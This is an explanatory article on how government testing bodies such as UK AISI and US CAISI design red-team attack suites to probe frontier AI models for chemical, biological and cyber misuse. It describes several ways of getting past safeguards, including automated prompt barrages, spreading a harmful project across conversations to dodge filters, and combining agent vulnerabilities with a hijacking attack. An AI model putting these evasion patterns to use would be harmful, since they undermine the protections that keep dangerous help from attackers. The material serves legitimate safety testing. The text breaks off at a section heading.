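# Designing attack suites for government red-teaming of frontier AI models for misuse

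## What a government misuse test is and who runs one

In a government misuse test, a state body plays the part of a malicious user of an AI model. Its testers try to get the model to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they record how much work it took and how useful the help was. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two best-known bodies that run these tests are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

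A New York Times article of May 2026, republished in The Indian Express, described one such test. Four AISI experts in London asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

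### How developers protect a model

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, including material on chemistry, microbiology and software security, and some of that knowledge is dangerous. Developers therefore use misuse safeguards, which are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Companies usually layer several of them.

The innermost layer is refusal training. After the model has learned to produce fluent text, the developer trains it further on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes what the model tends to do but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a request in an unexpected form may still draw that knowledge out. Filters are separate programs outside the model, often smaller AI models, that check the user's input or the main model's answer before the user sees it, and block anything that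 looks dangerous. An attacker has to get past both, and an input that gets past refusal training because it looks odd may be caught by a filter for the same reason.

Monitoring works more slowly. The company reviews its traffic for signs of misuse, sometimes across many conversations, and can ban the accounts behind it. A ban can't take back an answer the user already has, but it makes repeated attempts harder, since someone who needs hundreds of them may also need a supply of new accounts.

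Companies also vary a model's safeguards by customer. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards and gave it only to approved partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A test result therefore holds only for the version that the testers attacked.

### Capability evaluation and safeguard evaluation

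A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, while a safeguard evaluation measures how hard those safeguards are to defeat. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept the two separate from early on. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published before it took its present name in February 2025, lists misuse (chemical, biological and cyber) and safeguards as separate areas of testing.

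A result that AISI published on 1 December 2026 is a clean case of capability evaluation. AISI had built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and had planted no deliberate way in. Each model got a connection to the network, no login credentials, and one goal, which was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the outcome: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The figure of just over five hours in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) is presumably a single quick run.)

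The models ran without safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tooling, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on them. That is a fair description of the models' ability, but the result does not show how hard it would be for a criminal to get the same work out of the public version with its safeguards running. AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a human attacker's chance of success above what other tools already give. Measuring uplift requires a different experiment, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only an internet search.

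Misuse risk depends on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, so a tester who examines only one can badly misjudge the model. A model that can provide no useful information about pathogens poses no risk in that area, even if it answers every request. A very capable model may be tolerable if almost nobody can get past its safeguards.

In practice the two measurements are hard to separate. If a tester attacks a model and gets back a vague, partly wrong protocol, the safeguards may have held back a better answer, or the model may not be capable of one. To tell which, testers ask for a helpful-only model, a version with the refusals removed, and put the same question to it. CAISI says developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A tester without such a version has to break the safeguards to find out what the model can do, and AISI's *Early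 lessons* lists this among the methods for measuring capability.

### Jailbreaks and attack suites

Red-teaming, a term older than AI, means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. A red team testing a language model looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model comply with requests its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that works for one question may fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

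Universal jailbreaks are valuable to attackers because a dangerous project raises many questions, and an attacker who has one does not need a new jailbreak for each question. AISI uses the time needed to find a universal jailbreak as a headline measure. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The testers were specialists, and they still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

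A single red-teaming exercise yields a finding about one model, so testers need a repeatable test to compare models or to follow one company's safeguards over time. An attack suite is a set of attacks and harmful requests, with rules for running and grading them, that testers can apply to many models. It usually includes several attack classes, which are groups of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a success, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

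That rate can mislead because it doesn't show how the successes are distributed across attacks. Suppose a suite tries 20 attacks on each of 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 3% however those successes are distributed. If they are spread evenly, each attack works on about three requests, and a malicious user with a particular question would struggle to get an answer. If all 60 come from one attack, that attack works on 60% of the requests, and a user who finds it has little need for the other 19. If an attack must work on at least 50% of requests to count as a universal jailbreak, only the model in the second case has one.

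Suites also differ in whether the attacks can change. The tester writes a fixed attack in advance and sends it unchanged, whatever the model answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the approach in response to how the target model or its safeguards behave. The AISI experts in London adapted their attack when plain questions failed and they brought in their algorithm. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat, and their scores are comparable because every model faces the same inputs. But a developer who has seen them can train a model to refuse exactly those inputs while leaving it open to slight variations. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined person would do, but the result depends on who was attacking and for how long, so a better-protected model can look worse if a stronger red team tested it. Much of the difficulty in designing a suite comes from wanting both comparable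 scores and realistic attacks.

How far a body can go also depends on the calendar. AISI's *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing, which it presents as an ideal still under construction:

- A light tier runs automated tests within a few days, with one to two weeks for the whole process including checks and reporting.
- A standard tier adds manual work, including new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming, and the tests take one to two weeks.
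- An elevated tier, for large jumps in capability or worrying earlier findings, brings full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies with human participants, and can take several weeks.

AISI treats it as an open question how well the automated tests predict the results of the deeper ones. If the automated tests miss something, the deeper tests that would have found it may never start.

### Why governments test at all

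Companies test their own models before release, and the most obvious reason for a government to test them too is independence. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI likewise argues that an outside tester has no commercial interest in the result and can choose for itself which risks to examine. The choice of risks matters because a company can pass all of its own tests without having tested for an important risk.

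Governments also hold secret information that companies mostly lack. To decide which requests belong in a suite, its designers have to know where real weapons projects and hacking groups get stuck. AISI notes that detailed work of this kind often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. AISI has drawn part of its staff from British intelligence agencies. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the US government can take part in its evaluations.

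A state body can also compare several companies' models. Anthropic's red team knows its own company's safeguards in detail but has no comparable knowledge of Google's. The British government reported in a December 2025 release that protection varied across companies, which no single developer could have found from its own tests.

There is some evidence that the work changes products. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research, done in partnership with AISI, with concrete security improvements that both companies then described publicly. Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is CAISI's parent body and so is praising its own unit, but readers can check the companies' posts. AISI considers the science too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. Its researchers receive no information about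 how companies train their top models, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders have to take a fair part of the comparison on trust.

### The testing bodies and their resources

Sunak announced AISI in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The New York Times article of May 2026 reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, and that CAISI had about $10 million for the year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies some $80 million a year for AISI, so the £360 million must cover several years, and eight to one is the fairer ratio for comparing the two budgets.

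AISI also faces financial limits. It pays staff below the senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By the time it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order of 29 September directing the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the name change probably follows from that order.

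The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could now be softened for political or commercial reasons, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, independence is a weaker argument for a tester whose results pass through a political office before anyone else sees them.

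Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to the New York Times article, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the UK. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this work.

### What gives each body the right to test

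Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model. AISI works under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel access without new legislation. The British government has sent mixed signals on whether it wants such legislation. On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

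In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page accord with Trump that includes third-party evaluation.

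Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request access to a model and fine a provider that fails to give it. The Act ties this power to checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so the Commission does not have a standing right to see every model before launch.

Companies that give access voluntarily tend to provide more than they would under a statute, including helpful-only models and their engineers' time. But the tester then depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives it at least some reason not to embarrass them. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also depended on the goodwill of the US government.

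### The access dispute of 2026

In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It did not receive Mythos 5.1 when that model launched on 1 September. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI was still cooperating at that point, and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

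On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior US official defended it by saying that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

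A rule that the US tests first can leave AISI too little time to finish its own tests before launch. If American reviewers take their full 30 days and the company wants to launch soon afterwards, AISI has time only for its light tier and perhaps its standard one. Its expert red-teaming, which takes several weeks, would then run after the model's release, when anyone could exploit any weakness it found.

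The restriction lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Telegraph, which broke the news of the reversal, credited Narayan's lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not specify all of them and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

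So far it has held for at least one of the two companies. OpenAI said that AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 30 November, the day before that result came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies remain free to decline that help.

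## Specifying the attacker and the harm

Before testers choose attacks, someone has to decide which attackers a model's safeguards should withstand and which harms they should prevent. These decisions come first because they determine how long testers should keep trying, what access they need and which answers they should count as successes. A filter that stops a casual user may do little against a team of engineers with six months to work on it, so the claim that a model's safeguards "work" means little unless it specifies an attacker and a harm.

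### Turning a usage rule into a requirement

One procedure comes from UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper of February 2025 that came with a short template of questions. AISI wrote both for developers, but a government tester can use the same steps to check a developer's claims. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary on the institute's website, gives five of them:

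1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. List and describe the safeguards planned for the system.
3. Gather and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that held at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

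Step 1 often starts from a company's usage policy, which might forbid users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. A red team can't test that rule, because it only covers what users are allowed to do. AISI rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks, and a red team can try to show that the safeguards fail to meet it.

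AISI adds that it is valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions. Naming the actors is necessary, because every model would fail a literal requirement to stop all users. AISI's specialists had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested by the end of 2025. A usable requirement might be that the public chatbot's safeguards must prevent a person with no security training, working alone for up to a month on less than $1,000, from getting a workable plan to break into a company's network. It should also state the assumptions, for instance that this person has no stolen copy of the model and no accomplice inside the company.

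For step 2, AISI sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep threat actors away from the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as a routine for finding and patching new jailbreaks, keep the other two effective over time. AISI leaves out protection against theft of the model.

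The sorting matters for an attack suite because most suites send text to a model and grade the response. If the developer has exempted the testers' account from bans, the suite measures only system safeguards, and a company that relies mainly on vetting its customers will look worse than it is. A company can also look better than it is if its strict vetting gets too much credit, since vetting does nothing about an attacker who passes it.

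An attack suite supplies part of the evidence for step 3. AISI also lists red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated searches for weaknesses. It wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. For step 5, it sees value in asking outsiders to criticize the final justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details.

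### Why chemical, biological and cyber misuse dominate

Of the many harms governments could test for, including fraud, harassment and propaganda, UK AISI concentrates its misuse testing on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber offence. Its stated reason is that harms in these areas "could be particularly large in scale". UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes its test domains as critical to national security and public safety. Companies have settled on much the same list. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, while the misuse part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers cyber and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. These organisations read one another's work and consult overlapping groups of experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the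 list is right than it appears.

AISI's list omits nuclear weapons, which would top it if severity were the only criterion. Plausible uplift explains the omission. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or fissile material. Cyber operations are at the other extreme, because an attacker can conduct them entirely online and a model can do much of the work itself.

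Biology falls somewhere in between. The CSIS article cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial in which 153 participants used models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. So a model can help a novice write a plan, but nobody has shown that it helps a novice carry one out. I would not read the trial as proof of safety, since the models are now more than a year old, but it does mean that the argument for including biology in these suites depends more on how bad the worst case would be than on demonstrated uplift.

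Governments' secret knowledge is another reason to focus on these domains. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the body later renamed CAISI, warns that developers may lack access to experts on chemical and biological weapons. Governments have no comparable advantage in judging whether a chatbot writes convincing scam emails.

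The American draft covers a wider range of harms than AISI's list. It includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which it treats as current harms, whereas an AI-assisted biological weapon is a potential future one. Testers using a suite built around catastrophes can therefore learn very little about the misuse that most victims have suffered.

### The American draft guideline

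"Biology" is still too broad to test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers narrow such domains by writing threat profiles before they train a model. A threat profile identifies the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. One capability can need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

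For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate should count only the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools allow. It should also consider how many such attackers there may be and what physical barriers they would still face.

Under the guideline, developers should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those in the profile of the relevant threat actor. If the team falls short, developers can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or by dividing a complex task into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and developers should determine the minimum level of access the team needs to succeed.

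When the real task would be dangerous, testers use a harmless proxy task instead. The proxy should be at least as easy as the real task. If it is harder, a red team may fail at the proxy even though an attacker would have succeeded at the real task, making the model look safer than it is.

None of this guidance is binding. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after what NIST says was feedback from more than 70 experts. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, the latest event in Digital Policy Alert's tracker for the guideline, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, describes the guideline as an active initiative, but only as of August 2025. The project seems to have stalled, though people still cite it.

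Several commenters wanted more realistic attackers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for subject experts on red teams, instruction in common ways to bypass safeguards, and tests in realistic deployment environments. In its comments on the second draft, CDT (2025) accepted that accurate threat profiles might require sensitive information that a developer can't safely share, but warned against relying only on in-house experts, who have a strong interest in the outcome.

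The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had made the most ambitious request before the first draft. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which skilled experts pursue a malicious goal as a well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversary would. Their example was an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which fourteen three-person teams planned biological attacks, each from one of four scenarios. Some teams had one of two language models, and others had only the internet. Eight experts in security and biology assessed the plans.

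Such a simulation can take weeks or months, and Ee and colleagues would reserve it for threats that could be catastrophic. A standard suite can't reproduce it for every new model, but it can copy the attacker's limits by setting the number of attempts, the tools and the access to match. When the first draft of AI 800-1 appeared, IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked for wider use of red-teaming and for developers to assess capabilities with external tools as well as without them.

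Other comments dealt less with the attacker. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a submission that shares the draft's title, wanted developers to validate their evaluations and follow stricter practices for the most capable models. The main requests in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) included a mechanism for reporting misuse after launch. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes.

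### Describing the attacker in six parts

The American draft does not specify how to describe a threat actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) offers a scheme. The paper is a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, not an adopted standard, and it mainly addresses developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. But the scheme suits any misuse test because it splits the description of an attacker into parts that a tester can set separately.

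Zhang first extracted every description of an attacker from the CBRN and cyber sections of the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described none. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific description came from a small company, Magic, whose hypothetical attacker was a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all say in their policies that their tests should reflect what real attackers could do, but nobody can check whether the tests do so without knowing which attackers the companies mean.

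The vagueness affects the numbers. Zhang asks whether a test should count a model as failing if one of five attempts succeeds, or one of a hundred. Suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent. Against the same model and safeguards, an attacker with the patience and budget for five attempts has a 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who can make a hundred attempts has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance.

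Zhang's taxonomy has six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Develops AI capabilities new to the field | A standard vocabulary for sharing cyber threat intelligence |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Theories of skill and of tacit knowledge |
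| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything | 100 or more members with institutional memory | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | A cybersecurity model of who controls an attacker's equipment |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Recorded costs of past attacks |
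| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Terrorist planning times and the length of cyber intrusions |

The evidence for the money tiers is strongest at the lower end. Zhang draws on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The evidence for higher tiers is limited to scattered cases, such as the September 11 attacks at about $900,000 in 2026 dollars and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo at about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary.

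The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, the tiers are based on the 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases that had usable dates. The quartiles for planning time were 20, 95 and 285 days, but Zhang also gives the interquartile range as 20 to 95 days, which contradicts those figures. For cyber attacks, the tiers are based on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them, with a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang admits that the terrorism data cover preparation, while the cyber data cover the attack itself. The cyber data also measure the victim's alertness at least as much as the attacker's patience.

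The tiers are harder to apply than to understand. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. That description fits the lowest technical tier, but Zhang puts the researcher in the next one up, which is for people who run their own copy of a model. The other example is a criminal group that rents its infrastructure, and Zhang puts it in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. If the tiers' designer can misapply them, two testers could easily fill in the same profile differently.

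The examples still make a good case for describing an attacker by separate attributes instead of on a single scale from weak to strong. Both the researcher and the criminal group would rate as "moderately capable", which would hide the different kinds of help they need. The researcher already knows microbiology, so a test should look at whether the model helps with planning, whereas the criminals know little about their targets and would gain more from facts.

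### How two profiles change one test

For example, an attacker seeking help with making a biological weapon could be a lone novice or a funded group. The novice is in the lowest tier on every attribute except time, and has up to a month. The funded group has about fifteen people with defined roles. Some can build software around an AI model, and others can work independently in a laboratory. The group has access to an institutional laboratory, a budget of between $50,000 and $1 million, and six months to work.

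The novice's attack budget is easy to reproduce. One tester works by hand for up to a month with a consumer subscription. When Zhang checked in April 2026, a subscription to Anthropic's Claude cost $20 or $100 a month. A novice can also use jailbreaks that more skilled people have posted online, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider what may become public about getting around their safeguards. The novice's test should therefore include published attacks that no novice could have devised.

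Most testers can't match the group's hours. Fifteen people working 40 hours a week for 26 weeks put in 15,600 hours. A red team of five with three weeks has 600, one twenty-sixth as many. The testers can make up some of the difference with details of the safeguards' design, or with a helpful-only model to practise on. They can also prepare, as Zhang suggests, the steps that the attackers could already do, so that nobody wastes time on them. Nobody knows how many hours such help is worth, and the testers should say so in their report.

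The novice and the group also differ in access. Testers playing the novice should use the public product with every safeguard running, including bans, because losing one account may end the novice's attempt. The group can afford more accounts and can connect its own software to the model, so a ban only slows it down. Testers playing the group therefore need replacement accounts or an exemption from bans. If the developer has released the weights, the group can remove the refusal training and run the model on its own machines, where the developer's filters and bans don't apply.

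The biggest difference between the novice and the group is the success criterion. A novice needs help with nearly every stage, in instructions an untrained person could follow, so a jailbreak that unlocks two or three technical answers achieves little. The grader for this profile should require complete and usable help across most of the task, which is close to requiring a universal jailbreak. The group's specialists may be stuck on a single problem, so one accurate answer could be enough, even a terse one, if it tells them something they could not have worked out or looked up. A grader could therefore correctly record the same transcript as a failure for the novice and a success for the group.

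A model might pass the first test and fail the second. The right response to that result depends on how many attackers of each kind exist, which has to be estimated in the risk assessment because an attack suite cannot measure it. CSIS recommends that CAISI work with other agencies to develop tests of this sort, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

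### Can anyone know the attacker in advance?

An obvious objection to specifying the attacker is that nobody knows who will attack, what they will want or how much money they will have. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes part of this, warning that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, resources or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical. Abbate and Lekas, who commented on the Institute's first draft on behalf of a software industry association, welcomed its openness about the difficulty of profiling malicious actors. Records of observed misuse help, but they cover only attackers who were detected.

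Zhang replies that a test assumes an attacker even when it doesn't specify one. A test that allows five attempts per request, one account and two weeks assumes an attacker with those limits. If two laboratories make different unstated assumptions, they can appear to measure the same risk while each measures from "a different zero". Stating which attacker each laboratory used is useful even if they don't agree on the right one, because readers can then see where they disagree.

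I think the reply succeeds, and the objection is also weaker than it sounds because it confuses intentions with resources. Intentions affect how many people will try to misuse a model, but they have much less effect on how hard the safeguards are to beat for someone who does try, which is what the red team measures. A tester can set an attacker's hours, money, skill and access without knowing anybody's motives.

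A developer that states its own requirements, as in AISI's first step, can still choose a weak attacker and truthfully report that its safeguards held. Zhang proposes that developers commit to their profiles before they see any results, and that an outside auditor check that the tests followed them. That would stop a company from changing the attacker after a bad result, but the company could still choose a weak one at the start. A government body avoids that problem by choosing the attacker itself.

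A red team can also test how much its uncertainty about the attacker matters. Zhang's scheme allows ranges, and a tester can vary one attribute while holding the others fixed. If the safeguards hold against attackers with budgets of $1,000 and $1 million, the exact budget hardly matters. If they hold for five attempts but fail at a hundred, the testers most need an accurate estimate of how many attempts the attacker would make.

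## Selecting the classes of attack

An attacker profile sets how much money, time, skill and access the testers may use, but not how they should use them. A novice with a month and a consumer subscription could ask for help directly, disguise the question, copy a jailbreak from a forum or spread the project over thirty conversations. One of these approaches may work on a model where another fails. Designers therefore have to choose classes of attack before anyone writes individual attacks, and the suite can't measure a model's weakness to any class they leave out.

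Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes its full list of classes or its rules for choosing them, so outsiders have to infer part of the procedure from their papers, blog posts and model assessments. The division into four sources of candidates and four selection criteria is a reconstruction from that material, and neither body has endorsed it.

*Early lessons*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the clearest official guidance on turning a profile into a test. It recommends tests that follow specific pathways to harm, with testers realistically imitating the relevant attacker. If the concern is a novice, the prompts should show that inexperience, and testers could take them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Tests should also cover the whole pathway, because AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one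 area did not reliably indicate low scores in others. AISI was writing about capability, but the warning probably applies to safeguards too, since developers train and patch against some attacks more than others.

To select attacks for a novice who wants a biological weapon, testers can list what the novice would have to ask at each stage, which safeguards could prevent an answer, and how someone with a novice's resources might get past each safeguard. A novice has few options, and they cost little. When testers repeat the exercise for a funded group of fifteen, they have to add attacks that need custom software, spare accounts or a copy of the model's weights.

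### Where candidates come from

The most direct source of attack classes is the design of the safeguards. Each safeguard checks something specific, such as the wording of a request, the content of an answer or the history of an account, and an attacker gets past it by keeping signs of harm out of what it checks. For instance, a filter that reads one conversation at a time will miss a harmful project spread over several. Testers who know the design can identify such classes before they send any requests. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with AISI between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and gave AISI non-public prototypes of the safeguard systems. Few real attackers would have that knowledge, so testers then have to ask whether the attacker in the profile could have found the same weakness unaided.

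Published research and public forums show what an attacker can get without inventing anything. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research nonprofit, mentions a taxonomy of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. Forums give a better idea of what interests criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a GuidePoint Security consultant who said that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download it.

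Forum talk is weak evidence, but CAISI's tests of the same model partly support it. According to NIST, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Yet the model appeared potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The hackers may have found the model easy to jailbreak because they hardly needed a jailbreak to get its help.

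Threat intelligence, the record of what real attackers have done, can point to classes of attack that researchers neglect because they look dull. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) starts from two such records. One is a company's threat report on fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every step, including for cover letters and interview answers. The other concerns the January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel. The bomber had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. Neither case involved an ingenious jailbreak. The government specialists who join CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*) may know of other cases, but the public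 can't see which attacks they have suggested.

Finally, testers discover attacks themselves. In July 2025, CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. (CyberScoop attributes that first impression to OpenAI's engineers.) CAISI then combined the two vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack on the AI model, which worked about half the time. A team that knew only traditional software security, or only language models, could easily have missed this combined attack. UK AISI also discovered an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which it announced in February 2026.

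### Four criteria for keeping a class

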